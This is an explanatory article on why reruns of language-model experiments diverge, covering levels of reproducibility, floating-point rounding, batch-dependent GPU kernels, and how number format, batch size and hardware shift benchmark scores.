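# Reproducing experiments on language models: matching reruns, batch size, memory limits and harness settings

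## What does it mean for an experiment on a language model to reproduce?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. Researchers run two main kinds of experiment on these models. They count a model's right answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, or they study the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, as interpretability research does. Whether a rerun of either kind of experiment gives the same result depends on what the researchers compare.

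Suppose a team gives a model 200 arithmetic word problems and repeats the test a week later with the same model, prompts and random seed. The model gets 180 problems right in both runs, but more than 90 of its 200 answers are worded differently in the second run. Three problems that it got right the first time are now wrong, and three that it got wrong are now right. Most teams would write that the result reproduced if they compared only the totals.

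Those figures are close to real ones. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, took five separate sets of 200 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, and ran the open model Qwen3-8B on each set with a caching feature of the serving software off and then on. On average, 47% of the texts differed. About 1.5% of the answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right, so the score changed by 0.1 percentage points. With two other models, 43% and 34% of the texts differed, and the average score changed by less than one point. Unlike the imaginary team, Verma changed a setting deliberately, but in both cases the total score can stay the same while many of the individual results change.

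### One question, from prompt to score

One item in such a test might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling 3 trays with 24 rolls each and selling 50. The software that runs the test is called the harness. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering everything from input prompts to output metrics. The harness builds the prompt by adding instructions, and perhaps a few solved examples, to the question. A tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number.

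The next step is prefill, in which the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel. Every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw information from it. The serving software keeps these vectors in GPU memory as the KV cache. At the last prompt token, the model outputs the logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary.

Something now has to pick a token. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature 0, always takes the token with the highest logit. The alternative is to sample. The software divides each logit *z* by a temperature *T* and turns the results into probabilities,

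p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

and then draws a token with the help of a pseudorandom number generator. The seed is that generator's starting number and fixes the whole sequence of draws. Under greedy decoding there are no draws, so the seed has no influence on the choice of tokens, although a harness may still use one to shuffle the questions or select the solved examples.

In the decode phase that follows, the chosen token becomes the next input, and the model uses the KV cache to compute only that new position and produce a new set of logits. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Since every token is an input to all later ones, one different token early in the answer can change everything after it.

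Servers seldom handle one question at a time. They process a batch, and the batch size is the number of inputs that go through the model together in one forward pass. Memory limits it. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the cache for one text of ℓ tokens as

M = 2 · L · ℓ · d · (h_kv / h) · b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the model's vectors, h the number of attention heads, h_kv the number of heads with keys and values of their own, and b the bytes per stored number. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 8 key-value heads for 32 attention heads and 2 bytes per number, this comes to about 131 kilobytes per token. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 131 megabytes and a batch of 32 such texts needs 4.2 gigabytes, on top of the model itself. The batch size therefore often follows from whatever memory happens to be free. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source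 harness, the default is 1, but lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* also lists an "auto" setting under which the software tunes the batch size itself, so two machines with the same command line may not end up with the same batches.

Some tests skip decode. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which explains the design of lm-evaluation-harness, describes requests that return either a string or a probability. For a multiple-choice question, the harness can compute the probability the model assigns to each option and pick the most probable one, without generating any text.

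In the last step, scoring, the harness extracts the final answer, "22", from the generated text, compares it with the reference answer and gives the verdict "correct". The per-item record is the saved output, tokens or verdict for one item. The harness uses all 200 per-item records to compute the summary record, the short file of totals that the team compared. Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), saves both kinds of record in one log. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a log contains aggregate results and every sample with its input, output, target and score, and a user can load the header alone, without the samples. Other tools make per-item records optional. Users of lm-evaluation-harness have to request them with a separate option, and the shared format for evaluation results that Batzner and colleagues propose puts them in an optional companion file. As a result,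 the summary is often the only record left to compare.

### Where interpretability experiments branch off

As a model computes logits from tokens, each layer produces a vector, called an activation, for each position in the text. A benchmark run discards the activations, while an interpretability experiment reads or alters them.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports a typical experiment that reads activations. Khatri recorded activations at four depths of three models, at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens, and then trained probes on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activation vector alone. Khatri's probes predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a text message was spam. In an experiment that alters activations, the researcher replaces a vector with one from a different prompt,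 or adds something to it, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the logits or the generated text change.

From there on, the two kinds of experiment look much alike. A probe's yes or no on one example is a verdict, and its accuracy over all examples belongs in a summary record. But unlike in an ordinary benchmark, the token position at which the researcher reads the activations matters. Two runs have processed the same text at the last prompt token, but at the twentieth generated token they have done so only if they generated the same nineteen tokens before it. If they didn't, a difference in the activations there may only reflect different words.

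### Six levels of agreement

Verma separates three requirements: bitwise replay, stable task results and stable statistics. An older scheme, from Gundersen's *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), classifies a repeated experiment by whether it yields the same outcome (the raw labels a system produces), the same analysis (such as error rates) or only the same interpretation. Combining the two schemes and following the pipeline above gives six levels of reproducibility.

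| Level, strictest first | What the two runs have in common | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical activations or logits | Every stored bit of the internal vectors or raw scores | Debugging serving software; showing that an optimization changes nothing |
| Identical tokens | The complete output for every item | Tracing a bug to one code change; auditing a particular answer |
| Identical per-item verdicts | Right or wrong, yes or no, item by item | Error analysis; monitors that act on single cases |
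| Identical summary | Totals, scores and counts | Confirming the figures in a published table |
| Statistically compatible scores | Scores within a margin that the researchers state beforehand | Claims about how well a model performs |
| Same conclusion | The answer to the research question | Choosing between models or hypotheses |

Agreement at one level of the table usually implies agreement at the levels below it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference at the strictest level. With a fixed model and deployment, requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must yield bit-identical logits at every output position that both runs reach. The tokens are then equal too, because sampling is a fixed function of the logits and the sampler's state. Equal tokens give equal verdicts, and therefore equal totals, as long as the scoring rule is deterministic,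 which is less certain when a second language model does the grading.

Two runs can generate the same text without having identical activations. When Khatri changed only the batch size, with the models computing in a 32-bit number format, all the generated tokens compared matched between runs, but almost none of the activation vectors at those positions were bit-identical. The differences were too small to change which logit was highest. Whether this counts as an exact reproduction depends on whether the experiment needs matching text or matching tensors.

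Two runs can also produce the same verdicts from different tokens. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares an old and a new run of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. The extracted answer letters and the correctness readings agreed on all 799 rows of the test set, but the paper warns that the tokens may still have differed, because the comparison did not check them. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement over N runs separately for the raw output (TARr@N) and for the answer parsed from it (TARa@N).

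The step from verdicts to totals loses the most information. Any item in a pair of runs has one of four histories: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, or wrong then right. Only the last two are verdict flips, and the change in the score is their difference. With *l* losses and *g* gains among *n* items,

change in score = (g − l) / n.

A net change of zero can come from three losses and three gains, or from thirty of each. Verma recommends reporting all four counts, which requires the per-item records.

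Whether two scores are statistically compatible depends on the margin chosen, and more than one margin is sensible. If the 200 questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so a score of 92% on a fresh sample would not be surprising. A rerun on the same 200 questions calls for a tighter margin, because the questions are just as hard the second time and the score can change only if some answers flip between right and wrong. If six answers flip, and the flips are treated as independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √6 / 200, or about 1.2 points.

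The strict ordering does not hold at the bottom of the table. If model A beats model B by half a point and a rerun reverses the order, the conclusion changes even though each model's two scores are compatible. Conversely, a new prompt format may lower both models' scores by five points and leave A clearly ahead. Gundersen regards an experiment as reproduced when independent investigators reach the same conclusion from it, even if their raw outcomes differ. That standard is reasonable for judging a finding but doesn't help to track down a bug.

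Reproducing a result at any of these levels does not show that the result is correct. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition even when its logits differ from those of the intended model. Similarly, a scoring script that wrongly rejects "22 rolls" because of the extra word will reject it on every rerun.

### Three kinds of repetition

How closely two runs agree is a separate question from how much the researchers changed between them, and the terms for the second are inconsistent. In *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, uses "repeatability" when researchers repeat their own computation, "reproducibility" when an independent group gets the same result with the original researchers' materials, and "replicability" when that group gets it with materials it develops itself. ACM used the last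 two terms the other way round until 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) cites the US National Academies' definitions, in which reproducibility involves the original data and code and replicability involves collecting new data.

ACM's scheme classifies a repeated experiment partly by who repeats it. That seems less important for computer experiments. Gundersen remarks that if other people run the same program on the same hardware, only the person pushing the button has changed. Classifying repeats by what else differs is more useful.

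Repeating a run with the same code, model, items, settings, software versions and type of hardware measures how stable that setup is. Stability varies. In *Mostly Reading* (2026), five overlapping runs, all on the same queue of one computing cluster, produced identical text in all 1,393 generations compared. Two older runs from the same project, with identical code and items but a different number format, agreed on only 883 of 1,050 generations, and their records do not show why.

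A team can also keep the code, model and items but change the setup, such as by using a different GPU, a newer software release or a busier server. This tests whether the result comes from the model or from the setup. By default, the rerun isn't guaranteed to produce bit-identical results. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the library that much of this research uses, warns that results may differ between releases and platforms, and between CPU and GPU even with identical seeds.

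An independent replication uses new code, new data or both. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) distinguishes direct replication, in which an independent team varies the implementation but keeps the hypothesis and design, from conceptual replication, in which the team tests the hypothesis with a new kind of experiment. The stricter levels of reproduction become impossible as more of the experiment changes. Researchers who run new code on the old questions can still compare verdicts one by one, but new questions leave no items to pair, so they can only check for compatible scores or a shared conclusion. However, Gundersen argues that rerunning an experiment only makes its outcome more trustworthy, while new and different experiments add evidence for the hypothesis.

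Even the simplest kind of repetition may be impossible with a model that a company hosts. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) used 320 programs that two OpenAI models had written at temperature 1.0. Rerunning the analysis on those saved programs gives byte-for-byte identical results, but rerunning the generation step does not. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) similarly limits exact reproduction to the archived observations and counts new ones as statistical replications, since a hosted model may change after publication.

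A claim that an experiment reproduced is therefore incomplete without the kind of repetition and the level of agreement. ACM's full definitions, reprinted in *KheOps* (2023), include a similar requirement that the second measurement match "with stated precision".

Runs can diverge at several points in the pipeline. The results of the arithmetic may change because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Memory and time limits can cut an answer short or stop a program that the model wrote. The harness may build a different prompt or use a different rule to extract the answer. Sampling is random by design, and grades from a person or another model can also vary.

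## Why can the same prompt give different text when nothing is sampled at random?

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but the logits it compares can still differ between runs. On a GPU, the number of other prompts in the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when the top two have almost the same logit.

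### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fraction of fixed length. The bf16 format has 7 fraction bits, which allows for 128 values between 256 and 512. These values are 2 apart, so bf16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257.

When an exact result falls between two values, the hardware rounds it to the nearer one. If both are equally near, it takes the one whose last bit is 0. According to NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026), this is the default rule on the company's GPUs. Adding 256, 1 and 1 in bf16 then gives two different answers:

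(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 both times

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In ordinary arithmetic the grouping makes no difference, a property known as associativity. Floating-point addition is not associative.

More fraction bits make the problem smaller. Near 256, fp16 values are 0.25 apart and fp32 values about 0.00003 apart, so both orders give 258. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bf16, where values just above 1.0 are 0.0078 apart. Each small number is less than half that gap, so adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves 1.0, but adding them to each other first gives more than half the gap, and the total rounds up. In fp32, order doesn't affect this sum, but it does affect the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Even 64-bit numbers have the problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in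 LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

The 256 example exaggerates what happens inside a model. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) explains that 16-bit matrix multiplications usually keep their running totals in fp32, although some GPUs may round a few of the intermediate totals to 16 bits. Changing the order of addition therefore tends to change only the last bits of the fp32 total. Rounding to bf16 usually removes this difference, but if the two totals lie on either side of a rounding boundary, the stored results differ by a whole bf16 step. A forward pass contains so many sums that this is likely to happen to some of them, and the next layer then works with slightly different inputs.

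### From batch size to a different token

In the decode phase, each request in the batch contributes one token per step. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token as a vector with 4,096 entries, so the input to a layer is a matrix with one row per request and 4,096 columns. Changing the batch size changes the shape of this matrix.

The software library uses the shape to select a kernel and decide how to divide the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a GPU with two cores. If the batch has only this one row, the kernel splits it so that neither core is idle. One core computes *a* + *b*, the other computes *c* + *d*, and the kernel then adds the two partial sums. With four rows, there is enough work for both cores without splitting, so a single core adds the whole row from left to right, using no values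 from the other rows. For the row 256, 0, 1, 1 in bf16, the first method gives 256 + 2 = 258 and the second gives 256.

The effect is easy to produce on a GPU. Thinking Machines multiplied a matrix with 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied the first row alone by the same second matrix. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference was this large because the entries ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, so the sums contained products of up to a million. Repeating the test on the same hardware and software gives the same difference.

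By the time they reach the logits, these differences are small, and most of them have no effect on the text. Let *g* be the gap between the two highest logits when the model processes a prompt alone, and δ the change in that gap when it processes the prompt in a batch. The two tokens swap places only if

g + δ < 0.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often batch size changes a model's top token. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, in fp16 on texts that gave 32,640 next-token predictions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 predictions where the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. When they repeated the run with each text alone, no token changed.

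In a separate comparison of number formats on one type of GPU, the top token changed 320 times in bf16, 45 times in fp16 and never in fp32. The smallest nonzero change in the gap was 8 times as large in bf16 as in fp16, and 8,192 times as large in fp16 as in fp32. These ratios, 2³ and 2¹³, exactly match the differences in fraction bits, since bf16 has 7, fp16 has 10 and fp32 has 23.

Yuan and colleagues print the probabilities at a point where two bf16 answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The difference between the two logits in the first run was ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. If the logits were between 16 and 32, where bf16 values are 0.125 apart, a single rounding step was enough to remove the lead of almost six percentage points.

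Rare flips still change many texts, because a text has many tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also had a version of their model that they had fine-tuned on GSM8K answer 256 of the benchmark's questions in bf16, at batch sizes 1 and 32. They counted 197 flips in about 30,000 tokens, or 0.65%. The average answer had 119 tokens. If flips were independent and equally likely at every token, the share of answers with at least one flip would be

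1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹ ≈ 54%.

The measured share of answers that differed was 53.8%.

After the first differing token, the two runs no longer have the same input, so later tokens can differ too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again on a server that combined them into changing batches. Each output was 512 tokens long. Typically the first few hundred tokens were the same in both runs, and some outputs matched to the end. But once a token differed, the next stretch of matching tokens was close to zero tokens long for most requests. The size of the difference between the final texts is therefore a poor measure of the numerical error that caused it.

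### Three operations that depend on the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives the same bits for an input regardless of the batch size and the input's position in the batch. Operations that treat each number separately normally have this property because they involve no sums. Thinking Machines identifies three operations in the forward pass that do involve sums: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

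**RMSNorm** rescales a token's vector *x* by its root mean square and multiplies it by learned weights *w*:

y = w · x / √(mean(x²)).

The mean requires a sum over all entries of the vector. If there are at least as many vectors as GPU cores, the kernel can give whole vectors to each core. A larger batch then gives each core more vectors but doesn't change the order of addition within a vector. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so a fast kernel splits each vector between several cores and combines their partial sums, which changes the order of addition.

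**Matrix multiplication** has the same problem and one more. A kernel normally cuts the output matrix into tiles and lets one core compute all the sums in a tile. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles gives only 64 tiles, so more than half of the 132 cores on an H100, a common data-center GPU, would be idle. The library may then use split-K, which divides each sum of *K* products among several cores. Gond and colleagues note that the shape of the input determines both whether a kernel uses split-K and how many parts it divides each sum into.

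Tensor cores, the circuits in a GPU that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, cause an extra problem. Different tensor-core instructions may add the products within a block in different orders. An instruction for large blocks wastes most of its work on a small batch, so libraries switch to one for smaller blocks. At batch size 1, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all.

**Attention** adds up information from all earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text grows. During decode, each request has only one new token, which leaves little work to divide among the cores, so kernels often split the KV cache. If 1,000 cached tokens are split into four parts, each core handles 250. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reproduces code from a kernel that computes the number of parts from the batch size. For long texts, its formula gives 64 parts for one request,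 17 for four requests and 3 for 32.

The result of attention can also depend on how the server divides up a single request. Thinking Machines describes a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32 and handles cached tokens separately from new ones. With 80 cached and 48 new tokens, it needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, but if all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four. This changes the order of addition even though the text and batch size are the same, which may be why turning on a cache alone changed almost half of the texts in Verma's test with Qwen3-8B.

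Not every kernel is affected. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents to which batch invariance applied, and confirmed violations in 19. In the software that Zhao and colleagues describe, attention without a split cache is batch-invariant. The standard kernels for RMSNorm and matrix multiplication have only a weaker property, position invariance, which means that an input gives the same result in any row as long as the shape of the batch stays the same. Attention with a split cache has neither property, and nor does ring all-reduce, a common way to add up partial results when several GPUs share a layer.

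### Thread timing or server load?

An older explanation also starts from rounding, but attributes the differences to the timing of the GPU's threads, the many small streams of instructions it runs in parallel. Suppose that 100 cores each have one number to add to a shared total. They can use an atomic add, an instruction that guarantees every number is counted but doesn't fix the order. The order depends on which core finishes first, which can vary between runs with identical inputs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) treats such a sum as equivalent to shuffling the numbers at random before adding them. Yuan and colleagues also wrote that thread scheduling determines the order of the sums in a language model.

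Thinking Machines quotes Yuan and colleagues' account and argues that it misses the main cause. Its first piece of evidence is a script that multiplies the same two bf16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and gets bitwise identical results every time. The calculation uses both floating-point numbers and thousands of parallel threads, so together they are not enough to cause variation.

Kernels in a typical forward pass don't use atomic adds. There are often enough rows to give each core its own, and a kernel that does split a sum across cores can combine the partial results in a fixed order with little overhead. NVIDIA describes both atomic and fixed-order sums in an article on its CCCL software library. The library's fastest setting for sums uses atomic operations and may give a slightly different result each time. The default setting uses a fixed tree of additions and gives the same bits whenever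 the input, GPU and kernel launch settings are the same.

A forward pass is therefore run-to-run deterministic, and a server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches will return the same answers. But a user controls only their own request. Zhao and colleagues explain that modern servers add new requests and remove finished ones between decode steps, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server and how long their answers are. According to Thinking Machines, this varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give different answers at temperature 0. The answers would also vary on a CPU or on Google's TPU chips.

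Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Nearly all of the variety came from later splits, since only 8 answers had left the majority at that point. When Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

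The figure of 80 comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't establish a typical rate. The comparison with batch-invariant kernels also doesn't clearly separate the effect of load from that of thread timing, because those kernels fix the order of addition and so would remove any effect of thread timing too. Repeating a computation with the same batch is a better test. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this as a control in each of their experiments and never saw a flip, which supports the load explanation.

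The older explanation still holds for software that uses atomic adds. One common example, according to Thinking Machines, is the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel. Training and some interpretability methods use the backward pass to compute gradients, so their results may vary from run to run even at a fixed batch size.

### What has to stay the same

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports the most detailed test of which conditions matter. Cankaya ran several open models on rented NVIDIA GPUs with two common software packages, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without turning on any deterministic settings. Cankaya compared log-probabilities and, in Transformers, internal vectors too. When comparing decode under different conditions, Cankaya fed the model the same tokens each time, so a different token early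 on could not cause the later differences.

Repeated runs were bit-identical once five things were fixed:

- the GPU model
- the software stack, including the versions of CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs), PyTorch and the serving software, and the choice of attention kernel
- the quantization format, meaning the compressed form in which the model's weights are stored, and the kernel that reads it
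- the degree of tensor parallelism, which is the number of GPUs that share each layer
- the shape of the batch

Some other changes made no difference, as the table shows.

| What differed between runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ten repeats on each of seven GPU products) | Bit-identical |
| The physical card, with the same GPU model | Bit-identical |
| H100 or H200 | Bit-identical |
| A100, A40, L40S or H100 | Different |
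| CUDA 12.8 or 12.9, on an A100 | Bit-identical |
| CUDA 11.8 or 12.1 | Activations differed by 1–5% |
| Whole layers spread over one, two or four GPUs | Bit-identical |
| The content of the other texts in the batch | Bit-identical |
| Batch size | Usually different, but some sizes agreed |

The exception was a group of models with integer quantization, which stores weights as small whole numbers that a kernel converts back during the calculation. Cankaya tested Qwen3-8B in the GPTQ format. With one kernel, marlin, repeated runs were identical. With marlin turned off and nothing else changed, vLLM used the exllama kernel, and the log-probabilities varied between runs. Exllama's source code contains atomic adds. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large model with 4-bit integer weights, also varied, and Cankaya traced this to the same step. Integer quantization does not always cause the problem, since Qwen3-8B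 in another 4-bit format, AWQ, gave identical results.

Batch size had a less regular effect than the general explanation suggests. In decode, neighbouring sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results for the same text, probably because the kernels added the numbers in the same order for both. These matches became rarer as texts got longer. In prefill they became more common with length, and above roughly 4,000 tokens batch size had no effect. Prefill processes all tokens of all prompts together, so a long prompt already gives the GPU enough work, and the library is less likely to change its kernel when more prompts arrive.

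Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found similar groups in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For 512-token texts, the gap between the top two logits was exactly the same at batch sizes 8, 16 and 32 as when a text was run alone. For 384-token texts, this held only at batch size 32, and more than half of the gaps changed at batch sizes 8 and 16. A team that tested its setup only with 512-token texts would have missed the effect of batch size on slightly shorter ones.

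## How far do batch size, number format and GPU type move benchmark scores?

A changed token affects a benchmark score only if it changes whether an answer is marked correct, and some of the resulting gains and losses cancel out. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the score still varies. For one reasoning model on a 30-question benchmark, the standard deviation of the score was 9 percentage points in bf16 and 0 in fp32. For most other pairs of model and benchmark, it was 1 or 2 points in bf16.

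### One experiment in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they had up to 32,768 tokens per question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer more directly and had up to 2,048 tokens. The five test sets were AIME'24 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

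The team ran each model on every question with greedy decoding, using 12 configurations in each of three number formats. The configurations were all combinations of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of each format's 12 accuracy scores in percentage points, in the order bf16 / fp16 / fp32.

| Test set | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
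|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench Easy | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
| LiveCodeBench Medium | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
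| LiveCodeBench Hard | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

In fp32, no standard deviation was above 0.78 points. (Some of the zeros appear in the paper as values like 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which are rounding errors from computing the standard deviation.) Scores usually varied less in fp16 than in bf16, but they varied more in three of the 20 pairs, so switching from bf16 to fp16 does not reliably reduce the variation.

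The outputs varied far more than the scores. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced differing outputs for 99.6% of the questions in bf16, 86% in fp16 and 5.8% in fp32. The outputs first differed at token 65 on average in bf16, 395 in fp16 and 1,826 in fp32.

Answer length varied too. Yuan and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each question's answer length across the 12 configurations, then averaged over the questions. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, the result was 9,190 tokens in bf16, 5,990 in fp16 and 0 in fp32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was 211, 48 and 0. If lengths vary independently across questions, the DeepSeek model's mean length over all 30 questions in bf16 has a standard deviation of about 9,190/√30, or 1,700 tokens. Variation that large could hide a real reduction in length or be mistaken for one, which is a problem for research on shortening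 chains of thought.

### Why AIME'24 moved so much

With 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is less than three questions. The paper's abstract describes this figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but the gap between the best and worst scores was larger. On A100s alone, the six bf16 runs got 11, 13, 14, 14, 14 and 16 questions right, a range of 16.7 points. In fp32, every run got 13 right.

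A standard deviation of 9 points is about as large as independent changes could make it. If the model's success on each question were a separate coin toss, the standard deviation of the score would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 9.1 points.

The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 scores. Its standard error is about 2 points, by the usual approximation σ/√(2(N − 1)). Even so, two teams that each ran this model once, in different configurations, could easily get scores 13 points apart, since the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 9.15.

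On MATH500, where each question is worth 0.2 points, the same model got between 427 and 443 questions right in bf16 on A100s, or 85.4% to 88.6%. That 3.2-point range is larger than some of the improvements that papers report.

A flip is more likely in a longer answer. If flips occurred independently at an average rate of one per 1,000 tokens, 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one, compared with more than 99.9% of 10,000-token answers. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens often have nearly equal probabilities in reasoning models. After a flip, a long chain of thought leaves the model more room to try a different method or make a new mistake.

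Answer length is only part of the explanation, because a score moves most when the model can solve many of the questions only some of the time. In bf16, all 30 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's AIME'24 answers also differed between configurations, but its score had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points. The model solved about 11% of the problems when Yuan and colleagues sampled its answers at random, so most of its answers were probably wrong however the text varied.

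Averaging over sampled answers made the scores much steadier. At temperature 0.7, with 16 runs per question, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's mean bf16 score on AIME'24 ranged from 53.1% to 56.9% over six A100 configurations. With 64 runs, it ranged from 54.2% to 55.2%. The fp32 means were no steadier at that point, ranging from 53.4% to 55.6%. Once two sampled texts diverge, they are effectively separate samples, so most of the remaining spread is probably sampling noise.

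The greedy fp32 score of 43.3% was perfectly repeatable but about 11 points below those averages, so a repeatable score may not be typical. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs, or using fp32 for a single greedy run. They report that fp32 takes twice the memory and time of bf16. They try to reduce both with LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in fp32.

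### Batch size, GPU count and GPU type

Accuracy doesn't reliably show which hardware setting matters most. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in bf16, the standard deviation of accuracy was 11.8 points on L40S cards and 5.4 on A100s, but each figure comes from six scores. Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in such comparisons. They preferred a more sensitive measure, the standard deviation of the top token's probability at positions before the generated texts diverge.

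By this measure, variation was slightly larger on A100s than on L40S cards, at 0.39 versus 0.36 percentage points for the same model on MATH500. Using four GPUs instead of two generally increased the variation on L40S cards but often reduced it on A100s. Larger batches usually reduced it a little. The number format had a much bigger effect than these settings. On A100s, the variation was seven times as large in bf16 as in fp16, close to the factor of eight (2³) expected because fp16 has three more fraction bits.

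In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at token probabilities in more detail. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in bf16, each on a single GPU, with batch sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU and Huawei's Ascend 910. They ran each of ten test questions 50 times, alongside other randomly chosen questions. They then compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position, up to the point where any of the 50 texts diverged.

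About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the ten tokens had almost no chance of selection anyway. The larger changes occurred where a token's probability was between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. Fu and colleagues explain this with the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and their logits are *z₁* and *z₂*, the first has the probability

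p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))).

A small change *d* in the gap between the logits changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. If *d* is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.1 points. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities.

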